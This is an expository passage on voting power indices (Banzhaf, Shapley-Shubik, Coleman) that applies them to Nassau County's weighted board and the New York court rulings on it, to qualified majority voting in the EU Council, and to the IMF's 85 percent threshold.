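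Counting all combinations equally is easier to dispute. Banzhaf expected critics to call it too theoretical and replied that voting power is a theoretical quantity. He separated inequalities that the rules create from those that come from people's choices or outside events. For example, a Republican in a solidly Democratic state has little effect on elections because of how other people vote, not because of the voting rules. Some objected that his measure uses only close votes, and he answered that engineers measure a rope's strength at its breaking point. That explains why close votes matter most, but it doesn't justify counting every close vote the same.

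The argument also doesn't settle whose power a county should equalise. Residents affect a county board only through the supervisors they elect, so Banzhaf's full method multiplies a resident's chance of deciding the local election by the supervisor's chance of deciding the board's vote. In a large electorate, one voter's chance of breaking a tie is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, so a resident of a town four times as large has half the chance. Residents would have equal power if each supervisor's power were proportional to the square root of the town's population. New York's courts instead asked for power in proportion to population itself, which favours people in large towns under Banzhaf's model.

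### Finding weights that produce a wanted distribution

A county that must match power to population knows how much power each supervisor should have and needs to find weights that produce it. De Raaij, Duchin and colleagues (2026), in *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor*, call this the *inverse power problem*. They fix the quota in advance and look for the weights that minimise the discrepancy, which is the sum of the gaps between each member's target share and their actual Banzhaf index.

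A small group often cannot divide power exactly as intended, because it has only a few possible voting rules. The Banzhaf indices of three people must be, in some order, 1, 0 and 0; 1/2, 1/2 and 0; 1/3 each; or 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. So no rule can give L half of the panel's power and each deputy a quarter. Weights of 2, 1 and 1 are in those proportions, but they give indices of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 if the quota is 2 or 3, and 1/3 each if it is 1 or 4.

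Larger groups have many more possible rules, but this makes the search harder. Researchers have proved that the general problem is computationally intractable, and that some targets cannot be reached however many members a body has. Trial and error can work well in practice. De Raaij and colleagues start with weights proportional to population, pick a member whose power is off target, adjust that member's weight in the right direction and repeat. They stop after a thousand consecutive steps without improvement, often with a total discrepancy below 0.001.

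Nassau's board was a difficult case because it had only six members and one town, Hempstead, had 56 percent of the population. If Hempstead's two supervisors held most of the votes and a simple majority was enough, they could decide everything together. If they held less than a majority, or the county raised the quota above their total, they could not pass anything without support from another municipality.

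### New York's courts require a calculation

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, adopted much of Banzhaf's argument in a case about two other counties. Washington and Saratoga counties had given each municipality an equal vote, although Washington's towns ranged from 426 to 11,012 residents. Both boards proposed to weight the votes by population instead. In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*, Chief Judge Fuld (1967) held that the proper test was each supervisor's power to affect legislation by voting. A supervisor who represented 60 percent of the people and cast 60 percent of the votes would have all the power under simple majority rule. A plan would also be invalid if a supervisor for 5 percent of the people could never cast a deciding vote.

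Fuld accepted that some supervisors would sway their colleagues through expertise, wealth or reputation, and saw nothing unconstitutional in that. He concluded that a board's voting record was irrelevant, because only the power built into the voting rule counted. The boards had to supply computer analyses of their plans. Until they did, they could not rely on the usual presumption that a legislature's acts are constitutional.

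Judge Breitel dissented because he thought the challengers should have to prove that the plans were unfair, and nobody had shown that either one was. He also feared that the alternatives would be worse, because equal districts would either make the boards too large to deliberate or merge small communities into bigger ones.

Nassau's own plan reached the court three years later. Judge Gibson (1970), in *Franklin v. Mandeville*, ruled against it because Hempstead had a majority of the people but could not cast a majority of the votes. The board then hired a computer analyst, who reviewed more than 2,000 combinations of votes and quotas and passed a hundred of them to the board's attorney. The attorney offered the supervisors about half a dozen, and they chose [71; 35, 35, 32, 23, 3, 2].

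Hempstead has 56.2 percent of the population, and under this plan its supervisors have 30 of the 54 swings, or 55.6 percent of the power. The courts' tables list 54.6 percent, apparently by mistake, since their power column adds up to only 99.2. Oyster Bay has 20.4 percent of the power, North Hempstead 13.0 percent, and Long Beach and Glen Cove 5.6 percent each. All six members have some power only because the plan defines a majority as 71 of 130 votes. If it were 66, Hempstead's two supervisors could pass any measure by themselves with their combined 70 votes.

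Pittoni rejected the plan because Hempstead still could not pass a measure alone and Glen Cove had three times the power its population justified. He quoted the county executive, Ralph Caso, who had vetoed the plan and objected to saying that "a majority is not a majority" just to preserve the board. Pittoni also doubted that votes were all that mattered, and he repeated another judge's argument by asking whether a legislator with nine times as many votes should make nine times as many speeches and have nine times as much power on a committee.

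The Court of Appeals reversed him. Gabrielli (1973), in *Franklin v. Krause*, admitted that the quota was artificial and that the court had rejected the previous plan for the same fault, but courts had since begun to allow local governments more flexibility. The largest gaps between power and population were 3.8 percentage points above and 3.5 below, a range of 7.3 that he considered tolerable. Hempstead could block a measure alone and needed only one more supervisor to pass one. Merging municipalities into districts of equal population would disrupt the local services they provided. Keeping them whole and giving the larger ones more representatives would require a legislature of about 55 members. In 1974 the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed an appeal without a full hearing.

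### An extra vote that tripled a city's power

After the 1980 census, the county calculated new weights, [65; 30, 28, 22, 15, 7, 6]. The range of deviation fell to 5.26 percentage points, but the two cities no longer had equal power. Long Beach, with one more vote than Glen Cove, had three times as much power.

| Municipality | Votes | Population | Swings | Share of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead (two supervisors) | 30 + 28 | 55.92% | 15 + 13 | 53.85% |
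| Oyster Bay | 22 | 23.12% | 11 | 21.15% |
| North Hempstead | 15 | 16.53% | 9 | 17.31% |
| Long Beach | 7 | 2.58% | 3 | 5.77% |
| Glen Cove | 6 | 1.86% | 1 | 1.92% |

Long Beach's extra vote matters because Hempstead's supervisors have 58 votes together. With Long Beach they reach the quota of 65, but with Glen Cove they have 64 and lose. Glen Cove has only one swing, which it gets by joining Hempstead's presiding supervisor, Oyster Bay and Long Beach, who have 59 votes together. If the quota were 64, each city would have two swings.

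For measures that needed a two-thirds majority, the county required 72 votes. At that threshold, Oyster Bay, with 22 votes, and North Hempstead, with 15, had nine swings each, so Oyster Bay's seven extra votes gave it no more power on some of the board's most important decisions.

Five residents and the League of Women Voters challenged the plan in federal court. Neaher, writing for the appeals court, held that the Supreme Court's dismissal of the 1974 appeal settled the matter. He also ruled that the plaintiff from Glen Cove had no right to sue because she had suffered no injury, since the city had 1.92 percent of the voting power and only 1.86 percent of the population.

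Banzhaf's two-stage method gives nearly the opposite answer. It divides each municipality's swings by the square root of its population and adds the figures for Hempstead's two supervisors. By this measure, a Hempstead resident has about five times the power of a Glen Cove resident, an Oyster Bay or North Hempstead resident about three times, and a Long Beach resident about two and a half times. The plaintiff from Glen Cove therefore lived in the worst-represented municipality, although she was slightly overrepresented by the county's measure.

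### The Supreme Court declines the index

The US Supreme Court case *Board of Estimate of City of New York v. Morris* (1989) concerned the city's Board of Estimate, which controlled contracts and land use and shared power over the budget. The mayor and two other citywide officials had two votes each. The five borough presidents had one each, even though Brooklyn had more than six times as many people as Staten Island.

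The city used the Banzhaf index to defend this arrangement. It calculated that each borough president had 8.7 percent of the board's power and each citywide official 18.8 percent. It then divided each official's power by the square root of the population they represented, and added the results for each resident's four representatives. Using the square root reduced the measured disadvantage of living in Brooklyn. A Staten Island resident had about 6.3 times as much representation through their borough president as a Brooklyn resident when measured by population, but only about 2.5 times as much when measured by its square root. By the city's method, the maximum deviation from equality was 30.8 percent on matters outside the budget. The simpler population method gave 78 percent when it included the citywide officials.

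The Court preferred the population method and rejected the index for two main reasons. First, it found the index unrealistic, because the index ignored party, race and voting habits in elections and did not reflect how the board's members actually worked. Second, it regarded the right to vote as valuable in itself. In its view, if one district elects one representative and another of equal population elects two, voters in the first are treated unfairly, whatever their chance of deciding an outcome.

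The last reason conflicts with Banzhaf's starting point because it implies that a vote has value beyond its chance of changing the result. The complaint about realism is almost the opposite of Fuld's view in 1967, when he excluded evidence of actual voting because he wanted to judge the rule alone. Banzhaf also wanted to judge the rule alone, so he deliberately left out data about parties and voting habits. His measure is still a poor guide to whether Brooklyn residents got their way in practice.

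The choice of method did not decide the case. Justice Blackmun suspected that the Court was right to reject the index but added that even a 30.8 percent deviation was too large to be constitutional.

### The end of Nassau's system

Eight Nassau voters brought a new challenge after the Supreme Court's 1989 decision. The county argued that the Court had rejected the index as a measure of inequality, whereas the county used it only to assign votes, and that the Court had not considered a board whose votes depended on population. Spatt (1993), in *Jackson v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors*, found these distinctions artificial and struck the system down.

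The coin-flip model leaves out bloc voting, but the plaintiffs said that Hempstead's two supervisors voted as a party bloc most, if not all, of the time. Treating them as one member with 58 votes turns the 1982 rule into [65; 58, 22, 15, 7, 6]. Hempstead then has a veto and needs only one partner from Oyster Bay, North Hempstead and Long Beach to pass a measure. Its Banzhaf index is 70 percent, compared with the 53.85 percent of the power that the county's calculation gave it. Each of those three partners has 10 percent. Glen Cove becomes a dummy, because its 6 votes bring Hempstead only to 64.

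Spatt's own measure ignored the weights. He divided the county's population by six to get an ideal of 220,264 people per supervisor. Each Hempstead supervisor represented about 68 percent more than that and Glen Cove's about 89 percent fewer, which produced his total deviation of 156.44 percent. This test treats Glen Cove's 6 votes as equal to the presiding supervisor's 30. Almost any weighted board would fail it, however well its weights compensated for differences in population, so the figure is weak evidence of whether Nassau had chosen good weights.

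Spatt's argument about Hempstead is stronger because it doesn't rely on an index. With a simple majority of 55 votes, Hempstead's supervisors could control every decision, while with a quota of 65, the representatives of most of the county's people could not pass anything on their own. Spatt also objected that hardly any citizens could understand how their representatives' votes worked. He rejected the county's wish to preserve town boundaries, noting that neighbouring Suffolk County already elected its legislature from districts of roughly equal population.

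Banzhaf agreed with the plaintiffs' conclusion but thought their reasons were wrong. In a 1991 letter to the court, he wrote that Nassau had applied his index incorrectly, and that its distribution of power would have been unconstitutional even if it had applied the index correctly.

Spatt ruled only on weighted voting as Nassau practised it. According to de Raaij and colleagues, sixteen other New York counties still use weighted voting and set the weights by calculating each supervisor's power. The sixteen include Washington and Saratoga, the two counties whose plans Fuld rejected in 1967. Ontario County is also among them, and its computed weights for a three-quarters majority give the Town of Victor a veto with only 14 percent of the population.

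## How thresholds and new members shift power in the EU Council

In the Council of the European Union, a minister from each member state votes on EU laws. The Council began in 1958 as the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community (EEC). One of its six members had voting weight that seemed never to affect the outcome, like North Hempstead on Nassau County's board.

### Luxembourg's single vote

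West Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes, so the rule was [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1]. Luxembourg could decide a vote only if the other five cast exactly 11 votes in favor. Their weights were all even, so they could never cast exactly 11, and Luxembourg was therefore a dummy. With a quota of 11 or 13 it would have had some power, because the others could cast exactly 10 or 12.

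Mayer (2018), in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, points out that most textbooks leave out half of the rule. Twelve votes were enough if the European Commission, the EEC's executive, had made the proposal. On other weighted votes, at least four of the six states also had to agree. Germany, France and Italy had 12 votes together but were only three states, so they needed a fourth, which could be Luxembourg. Luxembourg's vote is therefore decisive when those three are the only other states in favour. This is one of the 32 possible combinations of the other members' votes, and the only one in which Luxembourg decides, so its Banzhaf measure is 1/32 and its Shapley-Shubik index is 1/60. The four-state condition also raised the Banzhaf measures of Belgium and the Netherlands from 6/32 to 7/32 and lowered those of the three large states from 10/32 to 9/32.

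Luxembourg also had a veto until the end of 1965, as every member did. In January 1966 the governments ended a French boycott with the Luxembourg Compromise, which let a state hold up a majority vote by citing a vital national interest. Antonakakis, Badinger and Reuter (2014), in *From Rome to Lisbon and Beyond*, follow the prevailing view that the compromise was only a political declaration and leave it out of their calculations. On that view, Luxembourg was a dummy only from 1966 to 1972, and only in votes on the Commission's proposals.

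Mayer also considers what happens if Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg first vote among themselves and then cast their five votes as a bloc. Any three of the four players (the bloc and the three large states) can then pass a proposal, so the bloc has a Banzhaf measure of 3/8. Each member has a measure of 1/2 inside the bloc, so its overall measure is 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16. Luxembourg rises from zero to 3/16, while Belgium and the Netherlands keep the 3/16 they had when voting separately.

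Mayer concludes that Luxembourg was not a dummy in the EEC's early days. His evidence supports only the narrower claim that the conditions that made it a dummy applied less often than textbooks suggest. The Benelux countries had an economic union and often took common positions, but the EEC treaty did not oblige them to vote together. Mayer also tries an index that takes account of links between countries. If all six countries can talk to one another, even a dummy has some power on this index, so Luxembourg was guaranteed a positive score.

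### The paradox of new members

Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom joined in 1973. The Council multiplied the old members' votes by two and a half, except for Luxembourg's, which it only doubled. The new rule was [41; 10, 10, 10, 10, 5, 5, 3, 3, 2]. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 1/17 to 2/58, or from 5.9 to 3.4 percent, but its power rose from zero. The other eight members could now cast exactly 40 votes in favour, one short of the threshold, and Luxembourg's two votes would then carry the proposal. This happens in 5 of their 256 combinations, when the only ones in favour are the four large states, or three large states with Belgium and the Netherlands.

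A member can gain power when others join, even though its share of the votes shrinks. Brams and Affuso (1976), in *Power and size*, called this the *paradox of new members* and found real cases in the Council and in the US Electoral College. A member decides a vote when the other yes votes fall short of the quota by no more than that member's weight. The paradox arises because new members and a new quota can make this happen more often for some of the old members.

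The 1973 enlargement changed the membership, the old members' votes and the quota at once. Greece's entry in 1981 shows the effect of a new member more clearly, because every old member kept its votes and the quota stayed at about 71 percent of the total.

| From | Members | Luxembourg's votes | Quota | Luxembourg's Banzhaf measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 6 | 1 of 17 | 12 | 0 |
| 1973 | 9 | 2 of 58 | 41 | 0.020 |
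| 1981 | 10 | 2 of 63 | 45 | 0.051 |
| 1986 | 12 | 2 of 76 | 54 | 0.020 |
| 1995 | 15 | 2 of 87 | 62 | 0.023 |

In 1981 Luxembourg's chance of deciding a vote more than doubled, while Denmark's and Ireland's fell from 0.082 to 0.051. All three countries now had exactly the same chance, although Denmark and Ireland had more votes, at three each. Felsenthal and Machover attribute Luxembourg's gains mostly to blunders in allocating the weights. They also warn against seeing the paradox of new members where it does not exist. For example, when Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, Ireland's Banzhaf index rose from 4.1 to 4.6 percent, but its chance of deciding a vote fell slightly.

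The same thing can happen on the panel of L, D1 and D2. Its rule can also be written as [5; 3, 2, 2], which is one of Brams and Affuso's examples. Suppose the organisation adds a trainee, T, who has one vote, and leaves the quota at 5. D1, D2 and T together have five votes and can approve an action without L, so L loses the veto. L's Banzhaf measure falls from 3/4 to 5/8, each deputy's rises from 1/4 to 3/8, and T's is 1/8. The deputies' combined gain is 1/4, twice T's measure.

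If the organisation starts from a 2-of-3 rule instead, adding T can have the opposite effect. With the same weights, a quota of 4 lets any two of the original three approve. When T joins and the quota rises to 5, which is still a simple majority of the votes, L's measure rises from 1/2 to 5/8 and each deputy's falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

*The Paradox of New Members* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2007) tested these three rules on 160 students, who bargained in groups over how to divide 120 points. Under the veto rule, a player in a deputy's position earned 25.2 points on average. When a fourth player joined, this rose to 29.8, although four people now shared the same 120 points. The two weaker players and the newcomer formed a coalition of their own in only 19 of 160 games, but the possibility alone seems to have improved their bargaining position. In the last four rounds, a strong player who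 made a deal with one weaker player took about 66 points, compared with 77 under the veto rule.

The researchers' bargaining model predicted a rise from 1 point to about 30. The actual effect was much smaller because players with a veto did not exploit it fully. The players were also bargaining over shares of a prize, so the experiment supports the paradox for people who bargain but doesn't test it for approvers who judge each action on its merits.

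### The present rule and its predecessor

CVCE's *Evolution of qualified majority voting in the Council* sets out the rules since 1958. Under the Treaty of Nice, once the EU had 27 members, a Commission proposal needed 255 of 345 votes, cast by a majority of the states. Any government could also ask for a check that the states in favor represented at least 62 percent of the EU's population.

The Treaty of Lisbon abolished the weights from November 2014, although governments could still ask for a vote under the old rule until March 2017. A proposal from the Commission now passes if at least 55 percent of the states, currently 15 of 27, support it and together represent at least 65 percent of the population. If neither the Commission nor the EU's foreign policy chief made the proposal, it needs at least 72 percent of the states instead of 55.

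A blocking minority must also include at least four states, so a proposal passes if 24 states support it, however few people they represent. This stops Germany, France and Italy, with 47 percent of the population, from blocking a proposal on their own. The rule hardly affects the indices. Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union*, find that it turns only 21 of about 134 million possible coalitions from losing to winning, and they leave it out of their calculations. Omitting it is reasonable for computing averages, but those 21 coalitions could matter a great deal if the largest states often oppose proposals together.

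No single set of weights can represent this rule, because it fails the same trading test as Canada's procedure for amending its constitution. An example using Petróczy and Csató's population figures starts with two groups of 15 states, each able to pass a proposal. The first has the five largest and the ten smallest states, with 72 percent of the population. The second has the second- to sixteenth-largest states, from France to Denmark, with 75 percent. If the first group trades Germany for Portugal and Hungary, it has 16 states but only 57 percent of the population, while the second has 89 percent of the population but only 14 states. Neither group can then pass a proposal, which would be impossible if each state had a fixed weight.

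Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, found another sign of this. They treated Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia as a bloc that always votes together. The bloc ranks above Germany on the Banzhaf index but below it on the Shapley-Shubik index. Under a weighted rule, the bloc's weight would be the sum of its members' weights, and both indices would have to rank it and Germany in the same order.

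Antonakakis and colleagues compare both rules for the 27 members the EU had before Croatia joined, including the UK. Germany gained most, with its Banzhaf index rising from 7.8 to 10.2 percent. The Nice rule had given it 29 votes, the same as Italy, although Germany's population was about 40 percent larger. Poland's index fell from 7.4 to 5.7 percent and Spain's also fell, because the old rule had given each of them 27 votes, nearly as many as Germany. Middle-sized states such as Belgium, Portugal and Sweden lost as well. Malta's index doubled from 0.9 to 1.9 percent, because Malta counts as much as Germany towards the required number of states.

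The Shapley-Shubik index shows the same pattern among the large and middle-sized states, but the small ones do worse on it. Malta gains less power, Luxembourg's power does not change, and Denmark loses power instead of gaining it.

These figures are shares of total voting power, which may have grown. About 2 percent of coalitions could pass a proposal under the Nice rule, compared with 17 percent under the Lisbon rule for the same 27 members. Poland may therefore decide more votes than before, even with a smaller share.

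### What happens when the thresholds change

In September 2023 a Franco-German working group proposed changing both thresholds to 60 percent but did not examine how this would affect each state's power. Petróczy and Csató examined this proposal as one of 300 rules, which combined every population threshold from 51 to 80 percent with every requirement from 11 to 20 states. For each rule they calculated the exact Shapley-Shubik index of all 27 states and the proportion of coalitions that win.

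They chose the Shapley-Shubik index because they expect governments' views to be similar rather than independent. But the proportion of winning coalitions, currently 13.2 percent, equals the chance that a proposal passes only if each government votes as if by an independent coin flip. For the Lisbon rule with the UK still a member, Antonakakis and colleagues put that chance at 17 percent under the coin-flip assumption and 38 percent under the Shapley-Shubik assumption. The 13.2 percent is therefore useful for comparing rules but is not a forecast of how often the Council will agree.

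Large and small states gain power from opposite changes to the thresholds. Germany, with 18.6 percent of the population and 17.9 percent of the power, almost always gains from a higher population threshold and a lower required number of states. Malta, with 0.12 percent of the population and 0.83 percent of the power, gains from the reverse. Changing either threshold hardly affects Romania and the Netherlands, which each have about 4 percent of the population.

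If the Council still requires 15 states to vote in favour, raising the population threshold first increases Poland's share of power, then leaves it flat, then increases it again and finally reduces it. Petróczy and Csató suggest that this is because Poland has about twice the population of Romania, the next-largest state, so a coalition that loses Poland can't easily find a replacement of similar size. They leave a full explanation to later work.

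The working group's proposal would make decisions harder to pass, even though it lowers the population threshold by five points. Sixty percent of 27 states is 16.2, so a decision would need the support of 17 states instead of 15. The proportion of winning coalitions would fall from 13.2 to 8.4 percent, and power would shift strongly towards small states. Any rule that requires 17 or more states reduces the proportion of winning coalitions, as does any population threshold above 68 percent.

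Changing both thresholds in the same direction has much less effect on the distribution of power, because the gains and losses partly cancel out.

| Population threshold | States needed | Coalitions that win | Largest relative loss of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (present rule) | 15 | 13.2% | – |
| 61% | 14 | 20.8% | Spain, 2.0% |
| 57% | 13 | 30.1% | Germany, 3.2% |
| 72% | 17 | 4.2% | Austria, 3.2% |

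If the thresholds were 57 percent of the population and 13 states, more than twice as many coalitions could pass a proposal as now, yet no state's share of power would change by more than 5.5 percent of its present value. Germany would lose 3.2 percent of its share, or about half a percentage point of the total power. Governments still might not agree to such a reform, because Petróczy and Csató found that every rule with more winning coalitions than the present one reduces the power of either most states or the states where most EU citizens live.

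The comparison shows at least that a threshold can't be judged by its percentage alone, though critics object that indices like these misrepresent how the EU makes laws. Lowering one threshold while raising the other can make agreement harder, and the effect depends on how the percentages round to whole states.

### Further enlargement

The number of states needed to pass a proposal can also change without reform, because it depends on how many members the EU has. Kovács and colleagues calculate both indices for two enlargements. In the first, six Western Balkan countries join: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia. The EU's population would grow by only 3.9 percent, but a proposal would need 19 states instead of 15. The largest states' shares of power would fall and the smallest states' shares would rise, which is another case of the paradox of new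 members.

Rounding explains part of this. Fifty-five percent of 33 states is 18.15, so 19 states must approve, or 57.6 percent, up from 55.6 percent today.

The small states may also gain mostly in their share of power rather than in their chance of deciding a vote. A state as small as Malta is usually pivotal only when the other supporters are exactly one state short of the number required. If every state votes by a fair coin flip, this happens about 14 percent of the time with 27 members and 11 percent with 33. The supporters must also represent enough people, which is somewhat more likely when more states are required. Malta's chance could therefore stay about the same or even fall while its share rises.

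If Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia then also joined, the EU would have 36 members, and a proposal would need the support of 20 states to pass. The EU's population would be 14.5 percent larger than now, and every current member would have a smaller share of the power. Germany's Shapley-Shubik index would fall from 18.1 to 15.6 percent. Ukraine would rank fifth with 6.8 percent, ahead of Poland with 6.1 percent. This ranking uses Ukraine's 2022 population of nearly 41 million. If its population after the war is below about 37 million, Poland would stay ahead.

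In *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council*, Ehin (2025) checks which groups of states could pass or block a proposal. She finds that enlargement would shift influence towards small and new members, and towards the east and south of Europe.

### Thresholds on a small panel

Under any approval rule, changing the threshold or adding a member can redistribute power among people whose votes have not changed. Petróczy and Csató illustrate the threshold's effect with a committee whose members A, B and C have 4, 2 and 1 votes.

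| Quota | Who can approve | Shapley-Shubik index (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A alone, or B with C | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 4 | A alone | 1, 0, 0 |
| 5 | A with B or C | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 6 | A with B | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 7 | all three together | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

A quota of 5 gives the same rule as the panel's, with A as the lead. An organisation that raised the quota to 6 for stricter approval would make C a dummy and give B a veto, even if it expected everyone's signature to matter more. Raising the quota once more gives C a veto too.

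If everyone's vote counts equally, such changes affect all members alike. Adding a fourth approver to a 2-of-3 rule lowers each person's Banzhaf measure from 1/2 to 3/8, whether the new rule requires two signatures or three. Requiring all four signatures lowers it to 1/8.

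## Power to block and power to approve

Suppose an action needs the signatures of all five members of a committee. Any member can block it, but each has a Banzhaf measure of 1/16. By comparison, a deputy on the panel has a measure of 1/4 but cannot block anything alone.

The figure of 1/16 is correct. A member's vote changes the outcome only if the other four all vote yes, which is one of 16 equally likely combinations of their votes. In the other 15, at least one of them has already refused, so another refusal makes no difference. The figure looks wrong because it combines the power to stop an action that would otherwise pass with the power to secure approval for one that would otherwise fail. Each of the five members has full power to block but almost no power to secure approval.

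### Coleman's three measures

Coleman measured the two abilities separately. *Preventive power* is the fraction of approvals that a member could have stopped by refusing. *Initiative power* is the fraction of refusals that the member could have turned into approvals by signing. Both start from the member's swings and differ only in what they divide by:

preventive power = member's swings ÷ number of winning coalitions

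initiative power = member's swings ÷ number of losing coalitions

The panel has three winning coalitions and five losing ones, including the one where nobody signs. L has three swings, which gives a preventive power of 3/3 = 1 and an initiative power of 3/5. Each deputy has one swing, which gives a preventive power of 1/3 and an initiative power of 1/5.

L could have stopped all three approvals, so L's preventive power is 1, which always means a veto. L is not a dictator, because L could have reversed only three of the five refusals. In one of the other two, L had already signed but neither deputy had. In the other, nobody had signed, and L's signature alone would not have been enough. D1 could have stopped only the approval where D2 refused, and could have reversed only the refusal where L alone signed.

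Coleman's third measure, the *power to act*, describes the whole body. It is the proportion of coalitions that win, which is 13.2 percent for the EU Council and 3/8 for the panel.

Few combinations of votes can approve a proposal in the UN Security Council. Coleman found the original council "nearly immobilized" by its rules and calculated that enlargement made approval slightly harder. Leaving abstentions aside, the original 11 members needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. Only 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations meet that condition, or 2.8 percent. With 15 members and nine votes needed, the figure is 2.6 percent. A permanent member of the larger council can block every one of those approvals by changing its vote, but can reverse only about 2.7 percent of the refusals that way.

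The three measures combine to give the Banzhaf measure. If each panel member votes by coin flip, the chance that an action passes and L could have stopped it is 3/8 × 1 = 3/8. The chance that it fails and L could have secured approval is 5/8 × 3/5 = 3/8. The sum is 3/4, L's Banzhaf measure. The two chances are always equal because each swing gives one approval, when L votes yes, and one refusal, when L votes no.

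Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting*, points out that the Banzhaf measure is also the harmonic mean of preventive and initiative power, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two. This explains the puzzle of the five signatures. Each member has a preventive power of 1 and an initiative power of 1/31, so the harmonic mean is 1/16, whereas an ordinary average would be slightly more than 1/2.

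Coleman's measures separate the power to block (preventive power) from the power to approve (initiative power), a difference that Leech argues matters most under rules that make approval unusually hard or easy. Rescaling either measure so that the members' figures add up to 1 removes this difference and gives exactly the Banzhaf index. This is some reason to treat Coleman's measures as the Banzhaf index in another form, as many researchers have done. The two measures also coincide when half of all combinations lead to approval, as under a simple majority of an odd number of equal voters.

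### Five approvers under five rules

The table compares every rule that requires a fixed number of signatures from five equal approvers. The fractions are unreduced to show the number of coalitions.

| Signatures needed | Power to act | Banzhaf measure | Preventive power | Initiative power | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 31/32 | 1/16 | 1/31 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 2 of 5 | 26/32 | 4/16 | 4/26 | 4/6 | 1/5 |
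| 3 of 5 | 16/32 | 6/16 | 6/16 | 6/16 | 1/5 |
| 4 of 5 | 6/32 | 4/16 | 4/6 | 4/26 | 1/5 |
| 5 of 5 | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1 | 1/31 | 1/5 |

Under the 1-of-5 rule, anyone can approve an action alone and nobody can stop the others from doing so. Four careful approvers therefore give no protection against a fifth who signs everything. Leech compares this kind of rule to a fire alarm, which one person can set off alone. Voting theorists often exclude rules that let fewer than half of the votes decide, because two opposing groups could then both win. Leech considers this exclusion little more than a bad habit, since it is clear whether an alarm has gone off.

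Under the 2-of-5 rule, the committee refuses an action in six combinations, when at most one member signs. A given member could reverse four of these refusals by signing, those where exactly one other member has signed. Conversely, under the 4-of-5 rule, the committee approves an action in six combinations, and a given member could stop the four in which one other member has refused. One stubborn or absent member cannot block an action that the other four approve.

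Under the 3-of-5 rule, it takes three votes either to approve or to block an action, and each person has the largest chance of deciding the outcome, 6/16. The 5-of-5 rule lets any one person block an action. This makes it the strongest safeguard against an action that even one member recognises as harmful, but only one of the 32 possible combinations of votes results in approval.

Equal members always have equal shares, so the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices are both 1/5 in every row and don't measure how strong each approver is. The unrescaled Banzhaf measure separates the 3-of-5 rule from the others, but it is 1/16 for both the 1-of-5 and 5-of-5 rules, which are opposites. Only Coleman's measures have different values for all five rules.

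Agreements among the members can also change the power to act without changing the written rule, and Coleman showed that they can raise or lower it. Suppose all five members must sign, but three agree to vote among themselves and follow the majority. The committee's power to act rises from 1/32 to 1/8, because the three no longer need to be unanimous. If three members under the 3-of-5 rule instead agree to sign only when all three favour an action, the power to act falls from 1/2 to 1/8.

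### The American veto at the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments and gives its member countries votes largely according to their financial contributions. Each country has a seat on the Board of Governors, which delegates much of its work to an Executive Board of 24 directors. Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes, but some important ones need 85 percent. In 1999 the United States had about 17.5 percent of the votes on both boards, so it could veto any decision that needed 85 percent. The Fund had raised this threshold from 80 to 85 percent in 1969, which let the United States keep its veto while contributing a smaller share of the money.

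*Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* (Leech 2002) shows that the Banzhaf index barely reflects this veto. On the Executive Board, the United States had 22.3 percent of the power for decisions by simple majority but only 6.5 percent at the 85 percent threshold. Japan, with 6.3 percent of the votes and no veto, had 5.9 percent of the power. On the Board of Governors, which then had 178 members, each country had about 3.57 percent at that threshold.

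Leech also calculated Coleman's measures for the Board of Governors.

| Threshold | Power to act | US preventive power | US initiative power | Japan's preventive power | Japan's initiative power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.983 | 0.276 | 0.411 | 0.116 |
| 70% | 0.03 | 0.9999 | 0.033 | 0.794 | 0.026 |
| 85% | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.998 | 0.00001 |

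At an 85 percent threshold, only about one combination in 80,000 leads to approval. The United States can stop all of these approvals and Japan can stop 99.8 percent of them, so the two countries differ little on this measure even though only the United States has a veto.

A veto holder's index equals 1 divided by the average number of members who could each have stopped an approval. On the panel, only L could have stopped the approval that everyone signs, while either of two people could have stopped each of the other two approvals. The average is 5/3, so L's index is 3/5. On the Board of Governors, an American index of 3.57 percent means that an average of 28 countries could each have stopped an approval. The United States is always one of them, but the index divides the credit among them all.

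Japan's 99.8 percent depends heavily on the coin-flip model. When 178 countries vote at random, support rarely reaches the 85 percent threshold. When it does, it usually only just reaches it, so losing any large member would defeat the proposal. Real proposals at the Fund seldom look like this. Leech notes that the Fund rarely holds formal votes and prefers to discuss an issue until members reach a consensus. If every country supports a proposal and Japan then withdraws, almost 94 percent of the votes remain and the proposal passes, but it fails if the United States withdraws instead. The American veto holds under any pattern of voting, so it is much more certain than Japan's nearly equal power to block.

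During the negotiations that created the Fund, the Americans wanted a four-fifths majority for major decisions and expected to hold a third of the votes. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, replied in 1943 that this would limit their power to make changes they wanted as much as it would help them stop changes they did not want. He gave the example of gold-producing countries, which might prevent the United States from changing the dollar's value in gold.

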